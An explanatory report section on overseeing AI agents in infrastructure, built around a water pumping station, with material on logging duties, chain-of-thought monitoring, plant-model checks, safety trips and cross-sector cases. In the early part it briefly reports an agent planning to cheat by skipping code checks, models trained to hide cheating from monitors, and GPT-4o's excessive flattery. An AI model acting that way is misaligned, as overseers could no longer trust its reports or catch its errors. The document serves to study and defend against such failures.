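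Even a system's developers may not know what caused its behavior. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Turri (2026) writes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that an AI system can go wrong at many points, including data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident. If a utility retrains its demand model after a shortage without saving the old version, it may fix the fault but destroy the evidence of what caused it.

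### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

The agent at the pumping station gave "evening demand is low" as the reason for its proposal. Many LLMs also write out longer reasoning before they answer. This text is often informative, though it does not necessarily explain what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code.

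But an LLM produces its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer. In the replays, changing only the procedure cut the number of low setpoints from 18 to 1. The agent correctly said that the forecast was low, but it did not mention the procedure, which mattered just as much.

Asking the agent afterwards is no more reliable. Its reply is new text based on whatever part of the log it can see, and may be a plausible guess. Training can also teach models to hide undesirable behaviour, as in research where developers penalised models for writing about cheating (described in Ezell et al.).

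Written reasoning is also more useful for detecting some kinds of harm than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that monitoring it works best when an agent can cause the harm only through complex reasoning, because the agent then has to write the steps down. The Forum, an industry body, warns that monitoring will miss harms that need little thought. Lowering a setpoint from 4.0 to 2.6 metres, for example, takes very little reasoning, so monitoring could miss it.

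Earlier evidence suggested that models would find it hard to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI instructed 13 models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and all of them struggled to comply reliably. Models with this difficulty would probably also have trouble keeping a plan out of their reasoning.

AI systems may become harder to audit before use, monitor during use and investigate afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how this could happen in a May 2026 report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI researchers then tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening in the most advanced models,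 some faster than the researchers had expected. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) covers other research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue to its bad behavior.

These findings concern the most advanced general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about a demand model. They matter to a utility that builds an agent on such an LLM and plans to use its reasoning as the audit trail. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up scrutiny to gain capability. A utility has no say in that decision, but it can choose which evidence to rely on. An agent's stated reasons are a good source of hypotheses to test against tool calls and replays, but a poor substitute for either. The agencies recommend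 software that flags differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did.

### What explanation tools can and cannot do

Explanation tools try to show why a model gave a particular output without relying on any explanation the model itself generates. CISA distinguishes this kind of explanation from transparency, meaning how openly people can examine the whole system and its development. A vendor could publish its training methods in full and still be unable to explain why the model forecast a flow of 310 cubic metres an hour on Wednesday.

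Such a tool can work well for a simple forecasting model. Suppose version 14 adds 9 cubic metres an hour to the evening forecast for each extra degree. The temperatures in the weather file were 9 degrees too low, so that error accounts for 81 of the 90 cubic metres an hour by which the forecast fell short of demand. The remaining 9 are ordinary forecast error.

More complex models can only be explained approximately. One common method is to change the inputs, one at a time or in groups, and measure how much the output changes. The result depends on the baseline the engineer chooses, such as an average day or the day before. If hot days and high demand on the previous day usually occur together, two reasonable methods may attribute different shares of the output to each. An auditor should therefore be wary of an explanation that gives precise percentages without stating the baseline.

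Even a correct explanation gives an auditor only part of what they need. The tool can show that 24 °C led to a low forecast, but somebody has to know that 24 °C was wrong. The tool also does not establish whether 2.6 metres was a safe level or who should have checked.

CISA encourages operators to try interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but calls it "an open question" whether these techniques are adequate for OT. It notes that they are designed to help AI developers understand their models. An operator at 18:30, with the level at 2.225 metres and less than an hour before the trip, must decide whether to override the AI, and a chart of input contributions may not help much with that decision. The doubt is strongest for LLMs, whose inputs can be thousands of words long. For a limited task such as forecasting a town's demand, a slightly less accurate model that an engineer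 can check by hand may be the better choice.

### Duties to keep records

The law requires some operators to keep logs, but the main rules were not written with AI agents in mind, or they specify little about what the logs must contain.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the records cover | Minimum storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system | Six months |
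| NERC standard CIP-007 | Operators of the more important control systems on the high-voltage grid | Logins, failed access attempts and malicious code | 90 days |
| NERC standard PRC-002 | Owners of selected grid equipment | Switching and electrical measurements during disturbances | 10 days |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. For infrastructure, these duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. The Act lists in detail what to log for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but not for other high-risk systems. A provider of AI for waterworks therefore has to decide for itself whether the "relevant events" to be logged include retrieved documents and permission decisions.

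To protect evidence after a serious incident, the Act also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household without water could not use it to find out why the agent lowered the tank's water level.

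The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its standard CIP-007 would help to show which account sent a command, but not why an AI system chose it. Another, CIP-010, requires operators to record software versions and authorise changes. That requirement should cover an AI program on a control-room computer, but it may not cover a model that a vendor updates on its own servers. PRC-002 requires clocks accurate to within two milliseconds, which would prevent the confusion over the order of events at the pumping station, but NERC's standards do not apply to waterworks.

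These periods suit sudden events better than gradual ones. If a drifting model slowly reduces a reserve and nobody notices for seven months, an operator that kept records only for the minimum period would have lost those from the start of the problem. CISA's voluntary advice goes further on content and suggests, for a predictive maintenance system, logging all the AI's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs.

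### Full logs and secret plant data

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an incident is also useful to an attacker. CISA asks operators to protect network diagrams, equipment inventories, control logic and safety information because these stay useful to an attacker for years. An agent that reads such documents copies parts of them into its prompts, and a full log stores the prompts. Even ordinary pressure and flow readings can reveal how a plant behaves. If a vendor uses the logs to train its next model, that model may retain some of the data.

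The utility therefore has reason to keep a complete log and to show it to as few people as possible. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and holding the complete one for investigators who ask. The pumping station's report could name the operating procedure and its revision number without reproducing the text. It could also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file, which would change if anyone altered a single letter. An investigator who later sees the document can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read.

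Redacting sensitive details often removes evidence. If the utility removes tank levels and flow rates from its report, nobody outside can check that 2.6 metres was too low for that evening. The EU's AI Act makes a similar compromise by having providers register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. Regulators can look up these systems, but researchers comparing failures across countries will have less information.

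## Barriers between an AI error and physical harm

To prevent a shortage, something between the AI and the equipment has to stop a bad command or limit its effect, because even a complete log helps only after the tank has run low. The pumping station could have six such barriers: one-way data flow, an automatic check, human approval, limits in the PLC, the low-level trip and manual operation.

Suppose the utility uses the pumping agent that weighs the cost of electricity against a penalty for low water. At noon on a hot day, with the level at 4.0 metres, the agent could issue either of two bad commands. With a setpoint of 1.5 metres, which is outside the operating envelope, the pumps stop, the town draws 200 cubic metres an hour, and the level reaches 2.0 metres at 16:00. A setpoint of 2.6 metres is inside the envelope but causes the same shortage as on the Wednesday in July, at 19:24.

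| Barrier | Setpoint of 1.5 metres | Setpoint of 2.6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data flow | Stops it | Stops it |
| Automatic check using a model of the tank | Stops it | Stops it if the demand forecast is right |
| Human approval | Probably stops it | Depends on how carefully the operator looks |
| Fixed limits in the PLC | Stop it | Let it through |
| Low-level trip | Cuts off the town at 16:00 | Cuts off the town at 19:24 |
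| Manual operation | Works if staff step in early enough | Works if staff step in early enough |

### Keeping commands out of the plant

With one-way data flow, the plant sends readings to the agent and accepts nothing back, so a bad command cannot reach the plant even if nobody recognises it as bad. CISA suggests sending only the readings or summaries the AI needs, through an audited holding area between the plant and the business network.

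It also means the agent can only give advice, and a person has to enter the setpoint. If that person follows the advice and enters 2.6 metres, the harm is the same as if a program had entered it. Data may also arrive late. If the holding area releases readings once an hour and the level is falling by a metre an hour because the pumps are off on a hot evening, the agent may be using a level that is a metre too high.

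The barrier fails when someone opens a connection in the other direction, perhaps for a vendor's remote support or a device whose built-in AI needs the internet. CISA advises operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. A utility that wants its agent to write setpoints must give up this barrier and rely on the others.

### Checking a command against a model of the plant

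The simplest automatic check compares a command with a list of permitted settings and values, as the software at the South Korean air-drying plant did. A stronger check calculates what the command would do.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built software that checks an AI agent's commands to a power grid before they take effect. The agent can propose to change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off part of the demand, or do nothing. The software first checks the command's format, then applies the command to a simplified model of the grid in its current state. The command passes if the grid stays connected, the lines and generators stay within their limits, and the cuts to customers stay within a set budget. Otherwise the software blocks the command, lists the limits it would break, and alerts a person.

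Rafy tested the TwinGridShield software on a simulated grid with 14 buses and 20 lines. Half of the 1,000 trials simulated an attack on the agent. A random generator proposed the actions, and Rafy set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time under attack, so the study doesn't measure how often a real LLM would do so. The attacked trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format check let all of them through, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording let through 210. TwinGridShield let none through, and it blocked no safe actions in the trials without an attack. It took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

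The result of zero is less impressive than it looks. Rafy used the same grid model to label the actions as unsafe and to check them, so only a programming error could have let one through. A second experiment is more informative because it gave the software wrong information about the grid. These are the shares of unsafe actions it then approved:

| Size of the error | Customers' demand wrong by up to this much | Lines' true capacity lower by this much |
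|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less damage than errors in line capacity. Some demand errors were overestimates and others underestimates, so they partly cancelled out, while the line capacity errors all made the grid look stronger than it was.

Worn pumps could make a check at the pumping station fail in the same way. Suppose the level is 2.6 metres, forecast demand is 340 cubic metres an hour for three hours, and the check assumes that the pumps deliver 300. It predicts a final level of 2.3 metres and approves the command. If the pumps deliver only 240, the level falls by 0.25 metres an hour and reaches 2.0 metres after 2 hours and 24 minutes. The utility should therefore measure the pumps' output regularly and add a safety margin, although a wider margin will also block more good commands.

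Rafy's test covers one action at a time and uses line capacities that Rafy assigned. The simplified model also leaves out voltage, so the software could approve an action that damages customers' equipment.

### One total score or separate limits

TwinGridShield rejects any action that leaves the grid outside its limits. That rule is too strict when the grid is already outside them, because a repair may take several actions, and all but the last will leave some limit broken. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied which intermediate actions a check should allow.

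A safety check could add up the overloads on all power lines and allow any action by an AI agent that lowers the total. Suppose two lines are each 10 units over their limits, and the agent proposes an action that would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The check would approve the action because the total would fall from 20 to 19.1, even though the overload on one line would nearly double. Checking each line separately would lead to the action being rejected.

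SiLR separately tests the action on a copy of the simulated grid and approves it only if no additional line exceeds its limit and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score, however it is calculated, can replace separate checks. Their argument compares two situations. In the first, line A is 2 units over its limit. In the second, lines A and B are each 0.9 units over. Separate checks reject a change from the first to the second because it overloads line B, and they reject the reverse because it more than doubles the overload on line A. But any single score has to rate one situation at least as good as the other, so a check based on that score will approve a change to that situation.

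One test of the checks gave Qwen3-14B, an open LLM, eight steps to repair a simulated grid, with up to three proposals at each step. On three chosen scenarios, the grid recovered fully in all 21 runs with separate checks, in 9 of 21 when proposals were chosen by best total score, and in none when the check demanded a complete repair in one action. The gap between the first two methods was smaller on the full set of 24 scenarios, at 120 of 120 runs against 96, and this larger set is the better guide to how much separate checks help.

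Checks based on a total score fail partly because they approve the first action that lowers the total, even if that action leads to a dead end. Rejecting an action forces the agent to try another, which may work better.

The differences were greater when the grid had broken both voltage and line limits. Zhou and colleagues listed 42,410 unsafe actions in such situations. SiLR approved none of them, while checks based on a single score approved 41 to 54%. A check that looked only for newly broken limits approved 63%, because it ignored existing violations that grew.

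All these results assume that the simulator predicts the grid exactly, and Rafy's second experiment suggests how much could go wrong if it doesn't. SiLR's 5% allowance also applies at every step, so an overload could grow by 48% over eight steps. A check can't supply a good action if the LLM never proposes one. In a second simulation, of energy use in buildings, Gemma-3-12B succeeded in only 10 of 15 runs. In the scenario where the model got stuck, SiLR had approved all of the model's proposals.

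### Human approval

An operator may know something that no model includes, such as a burst main in the next district. CISA lists this kind of context among the benefits of human approval, along with catching errors and keeping staff in practice. It suggests putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. For AI that alters control logic itself, it suggests pausing for human review when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor reading raises concern. CISA cites no experiments on how well people perform this role.

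Experiments with other automated aids give some reason to doubt that operators will catch an AI's errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to report, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. Psychologists call this automation bias. An operator who approves a setpoint in six seconds may be making the same mistake, although a control room differs from a flight simulator.

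The time an operator has to respond depends on whether the agent needs approval before it acts. If it does, a slow operator usually costs the utility only some savings. If the agent acts immediately and the operator can only cancel, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and respond before the tank runs low. After the noon command for 1.5 metres, the operator has four hours. If the same command comes at 17:00, when the level is 2.6 metres and demand has risen to 400 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 36 minutes.

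Waiting for approval can also do harm, because the level may need to be raised urgently before a hot evening. The utility could let the agent raise the setpoint without approval, up to a safe maximum and except during maintenance, but require approval to lower it. If nobody answers a request to lower the setpoint, it should stay the same.

This rule would also reduce the operator's workload, which affects how many errors get through. An operator who catches 90% of bad proposals when reading carefully, but reads only half of them carefully, catches 45%. Suppose the agent makes one proposal an hour and the operator has 48 minutes a day to review them, or two minutes each. If only four a day needed approval, the operator would have 12 minutes for each, enough to check the weather forecast and the date of the operating procedure. False alarms take up the same review time, so the utility has to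 count them too.

Approval also depends on skills that people can lose. CISA warns that staff without the right skills may misinterpret the AI's outputs. An operator who has not planned a tank level for two years has little basis for judging the agent's plan. On some days, the utility could ask operators to write down their own setpoint before they see the agent's. This keeps them in practice, and a large difference between the two setpoints is a reason to look more closely.

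### Limits in the controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) can reject any setpoint outside a fixed range, regardless of who sent it. If the minimum is 2.4 metres, the PLC would reject a setpoint of 1.5 metres but accept one of 2.6 metres.

Engineers also have to decide what the PLC does after refusing a setpoint. Some controllers replace an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one. Here, the PLC would change 1.5 metres to 2.4, the level would fall to 2.4 metres by 15:12, and the trip would cut off the town at 18:36. A better design would keep the last accepted setpoint of 4.0 metres and raise an alarm, so that the town would have water all evening and someone would investigate the agent.

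A limit that varies with the time of day could also stop the setpoint of 2.6 metres. The station's current procedure requires at least 3.5 metres at 17:00 on summer weekdays. Engineers could program the PLC to reject any lower setpoint between noon and 20:00 on those days, which would be more dependable than expecting an agent to read the right revision of a manual. If the tank held 3.5 metres at 17:00, it would still hold 2.75 metres at 20:00 after three hours of high demand.

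Limits in the PLC give no protection if the agent can rewrite them, so the agent should be able to change setpoints but not the PLC's program. The limits also need updating when the town grows, and they work only if the ordinary level sensor is accurate.

### The safety instrumented system

If a bad command gets past all these barriers, the low-level trip closes the outlet at 2.0 metres. The trip is a safety instrumented system with a single function. Engineers use a hazard and risk analysis to decide how dependable such a function must be, according to slides from an event held by the automation engineers' society ISA (2024). They then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1, the lowest, to 4.

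CISA's advice that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT applies most clearly to the trip. The trip follows one rule, which engineers can test at every level from full to empty, whereas no practical test could cover every input to an LLM.

The trip can still fail. For example, the outlet valve might seize in the open position, and nobody would know until the next test or the next low level. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. If such failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the trip every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is approximately:

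PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. With 2 failures per million hours and one test a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00876. The trip would fail about once in 114 times the station needed it. This PFD is within the SIL 2 range of 0.001 to 0.01.

The number of accidents, in which the trip fails and air enters the pipes, also depends on how often the level reaches 2.0 metres. Engineers call this frequency the demand rate (a demand on the trip, not the town's demand for water). Suppose the level used to reach 2.0 metres once in ten years, and the AI's smaller reserves raise that to once a year.

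| Demands on the trip | Expected accidents with yearly tests | Expected accidents with tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | One in about 1,140 years | One in about 2,280 years |
| One a year | One in about 114 years | One in about 228 years |

Accidents become ten times as frequent even though the trip has not changed. A utility that installs AI therefore has to revisit the hazard analysis even if the AI has no connection to the trip. It should also record every time the level comes close to 2.0 metres, because two demands in the first year would be strong evidence that the old estimate no longer holds.

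To get back to one accident in 1,140 years through testing alone, staff would have to test the trip about every five weeks. Each test takes work and creates a small risk that someone leaves the trip disconnected. Keeping more water in the tank is usually better, and it also means fewer supply cuts for the town.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is accurate only when demands are rare. With ten demands a year, it gives one accident every 11 years, which is far too pessimistic. The trip fails dangerously only about once in 57 years, and the first accident afterwards would reveal the failure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, therefore uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the PFD when demands come more than once a year.

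The failure rate itself is an estimate. A draft part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard (IEC, 2025) includes guidance on calculating such rates from plant records, with statistical bounds. Suppose a company has run 34 identical trips for five years, about 1.5 million hours in total, without a dangerous failure. It can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2 per million hours. A utility with one trip and the same clean record could rule out only rates above about 68 per million hours.

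The calculation also assumes that whatever caused the low level did not disable the trip, which is why the trip has its own sensor. The trip protects only against the hazard it was designed for. It would not stop the agent from starting a pump while a technician was working on it, or from overfilling the tank.

### Running the plant by hand

When operators no longer trust the automation, they can run the pumps by hand. This is feasible at the pumping station because the level changes slowly. With demand at 200 cubic metres an hour, the pumps at full power raise the level from 3.0 to 4.5 metres in six hours, and with the pumps off it falls back in three. A technician would have to start and stop the pumps once every nine hours. But a company with 40 stations might need to do this at all of them on the same day, and a hot evening leaves less time between visits.

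*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 40% of 696 practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey did not know whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Only 15% said they could, and 34% said they were partially capable.

Security leaders were much more confident in a separate survey. All of them expected production to continue if attackers took over the business network, and 62% expected to manage on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys used different questions and that SANS does not say how many leaders answered.

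These figures concern cyberattacks. An AI failure would usually leave the central control system working, so most plants could return to conventional automation, which is much easier than manual operation. The survey still indicates how rarely operators practise. According to Zorz, only 58% of the leaders' emergency exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to take part, compared with 83% for business IT security staff. Hinton adds that 16% of organisations have never formally tested their plans for keeping operations going.

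A plan for reduced or manual operation is not enough either. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised one, but the question did not cover how long they could keep operating that way.

Manual operation often depends on a few experienced people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two of them would delay the response to an incident or create severe risk. These people retire with or without AI, but when a plant runs smoothly on AI, the loss may go unnoticed until the AI fails. The utility could test its dependence on them by running one station by hand for 48 hours in mild weather, with newer staff in charge and an experienced operator watching.

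### When switching off the AI is unsafe

Switching off an AI system does not undo what it has already done. Suppose the agent lowers the level setpoint to 2.6 metres at noon and an operator switches the agent off at 15:00. The PLC keeps the 2.6-metre setpoint, so the trip still cuts off the town's water at 19:24. If the operator also restores the setpoint to 4.0 metres at 15:00, the level rises to 3.1 metres by 17:00 and is still 2.35 metres at 20:00. The operator has until 16:24 to restore the setpoint, because after that the pumps can't build up enough water before the evening peak. The off switch should therefore also restore a safe setpoint.

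The safest response when an AI stops working depends on the equipment it controls. Stopping a pump protects a technician working on it, but may leave a town without water. At a wastewater plant, switching off the blowers would deprive the bacteria of oxygen, so a fixed, generous supply of air is usually safer. CISA wants AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, and advises that operators' safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace them. It also suggests that vendor contracts state when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over this.

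The conventional controls may no longer suit the plant. A fixed level of 4.0 metres was enough before the bottling plant opened, but the utility may not have checked it since. Switching off the AI can also remove warnings of leaks or failing pumps if the same software provides them. The utility should regularly test its conventional controls against current demand, before it needs them.

A company that switches off many AI systems at once can cause a sudden jump in demand. If 40 stations each take 200 cubic metres of water an hour from a regional reservoir, they draw 8,000 in total. If they all return to a water-level setpoint of 4.0 metres at the same time and run their pumps at full power, they draw 12,000. The company could avoid the jump by restoring the stations in groups, starting with those that have the least water.

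### Whether learned components can be certified

CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as AI. CISA's definition is broad enough to include some fixed-rule safety instrumented systems, which engineers have long certified. Components that learn from data are much harder to certify.

Functional safety standards distinguish random failures, such as a worn valve that seizes, from systematic ones, which result from mistakes in design. The formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD) deals with random failures. A demand model that has no data on a bottling plant has a systematic fault, because it will be wrong whenever the plant is running. A failure rate per hour would be of little use in describing this fault. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, a guide from the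 Institution of Engineering and Technology, therefore treats data as a source of systematic errors.

Testing alone is a slow way to make up for this. If engineers wanted to replace the trip's rule with a learned model, 300 successful tests in a row would show only that the model fails less than about 1% of the time, as in the agent's acceptance test. That is the minimum for SIL 2, and SIL 3 would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The station has one real demand a year, so nearly all the tests would have to be simulations, and their results would be only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests each time they retrained the model.

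The standards are only beginning to cover such components. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to two classes of AI software. Engineers can develop and review Class I software using existing safety methods. Class II software needs extra methods, and the draft covers it only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A small regression model might fit Class I and a neural network Class II, but an LLM would be hard to fit into either.

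According to the IEC's draft foreword, the first part of the new edition limits its requirements on AI, human factors and security to the hazard and risk analysis, and refers to outside guidance for the rest.

For most utilities, the practical solution is to certify the equipment around the AI. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The pumping station's trip is the third kind, and engineers can certify it without certifying the agent, as long as their hazard analysis includes the extra demands the agent may place on it.

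A utility that wants to put a learned model inside the safety function will have to rely mainly on TS 22440, which is still incomplete. According to ISO/IEC, the part with examples of how to apply it was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

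## Which risk categories carry over to other sectors

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their five categories of agent risk for ordinary IT environments and refer readers to CISA's guide for the governance of AI in OT. A water utility that applies the categories to a pump is therefore using them outside the setting they were written for. The agencies also advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". That advice is sound for an agent that pays invoices, but a remedy designed for software can fail when an agent sets a tank level, because that agent is also part of a physical process.

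For example, the agencies want agents to stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person. That usually works for invoices, but stopping the pumping agent does not restore a setpoint it has already lowered.

### Five properties to compare

The risk categories carry over easily to other sectors, because any organisation can give software too much access or lose track of what the software did. Whether a remedy works in a new sector depends mainly on five properties.

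One difference between sectors is how quickly an error causes harm. Human approval works when people have time to think, as they usually do at the pumping station. But a car travelling at 105 kilometres an hour covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote assistant might need to study a camera image.

Whether harm can be reversed also matters across sectors. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions partly by reversibility, and keeping earlier versions of the agent so that staff can restore one that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version repairs the software but doesn't undo physical effects, such as a drained tank or a dose of medicine already given.

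A system may have no safe state, or its safe state may depend on the circumstances. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, can usually stop safely if the drug is a painkiller, but stopping could be fatal if the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure.

Some sectors also lack an independent safety layer like the station's low-level trip. Many infusion pumps block doses above a fixed maximum, but nothing similar protects a patient from a missed diagnosis, because no physical value crosses a limit when a doctor fails to order a treatment.

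Finally, sectors differ in who must be able to audit the system. A bank has to answer customers who dispute a payment, while a hospital has to explain a decision to one patient without exposing other patients' records.

| Property | Pumping station | Infusion pump | Bank payment | Driverless car on a freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | Usually hours | Minutes to hours | Seconds to days | Seconds |
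| Can staff reverse the harm? | Supply returns when the tank refills | Often not | Sometimes, if the money is still in the account | Not after a crash |
| Safe state | Depends on the level and the time of day | Depends on the drug | Hold the payment | Off the road, or on a wide shoulder |
| Independent safety layer | Low-level trip | Fixed maximum dose | Transaction limit | Emergency braking, which can't recognise a closed lane |
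| Who must audit it | Utility and water regulator | Manufacturer, hospital and device regulator | Bank, supervisor and customer | Company, road regulator and crash investigators |

### Hospitals and medical devices

Hospital alarms can fail in the same way as utility alarms. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Patients had sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, yet it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

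Epic had reported considerably better accuracy. The model may have been outside its region of validity in Michigan, although different definitions of sepsis could explain part of the gap. Either way, the remedies for unreliable alarms at a pumping station also apply here, namely testing the model on local data and comparing the false alarms with the base rate. The stakes are higher because the only safety layer behind the model was a nurse or doctor noticing that the patient was getting worse.

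Retraining such a model can require new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so one that retrains its model every few months could have to apply repeatedly. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device's intended use stays the same.

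A utility could write a similar plan into its contract for the pumping station's demand model, even though no regulator has to clear the model. The plan might let the supplier retrain the model as long as the new version's average error on last summer's ten hottest evenings stays below 20 cubic metres an hour. Adding a new input would need the utility's permission. Such a plan works less well for an agent built on a rented LLM, because the supplier can't promise to test changes that the LLM's developer makes without notice.

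### Banking and payments

Finance is closest to the agencies' examples, in which AI agents approve purchases, make payments and handle refunds. Banks already use several of the recommended remedies, such as spending limits and a second person's approval.

The main difference is speed. In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, an old function on the eighth began sending orders without registering that they had been filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The software was conventional, but an AI agent with the same access could fail just as quickly.

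Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there as well. Returning to an earlier version, one of the agencies' remedies for a misbehaving agent, made this failure worse. The safe state was to send no orders. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to keep automatic limits on the orders they send to the market. These limits serve much the same purpose as the fixed range in the pumping station's PLC.

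Stopping is safe for a single order or payment but not for a whole payment system. A bank that holds one suspicious payment delays one supplier, but if it holds every payment, shops can't take cards and employers can't pay wages. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, addresses this in its operational risk standard, CPS 230, which has been in force since July 2025 and requires a bank to identify its critical operations, including payments, and set the longest disruption it will tolerate. If a disruption exceeds that limit, the bank must notify APRA within 24 hours.

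The duty to report applies whatever the cause, so a bank can't delay its report while it argues about whether an agent or an employee was at fault. The same rule would suit waterworks, because a household without water has the same problem whether the AI or the operator chose the setpoint.

### Road transport

Waymo's difficulties on American freeways in 2026 show why a driverless taxi can be unsafe even when it stops, and how hard it can be to fix a model's handling of unusual conditions.

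In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In its recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo blames software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Such wrong priorities are similar to the pumping agent's low penalty for an empty tank.

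Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and resumed the service later in the year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. On 6 November, one car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and so in effect served as the independent safety layer.

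The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, and in late November it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

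Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the ban, because an average over all driving is a poor guide to performance in a situation that makes up a tiny part of it. Similarly, a demand model's average error over a year is a poor guide to its error on the hottest evening.

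Failed repairs are a separate concern. Federal regulators are also asking whether a late 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. A change plan like the FDA's, with tests that a new version must pass before release, would be useful.

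#### Where a car can safely stop

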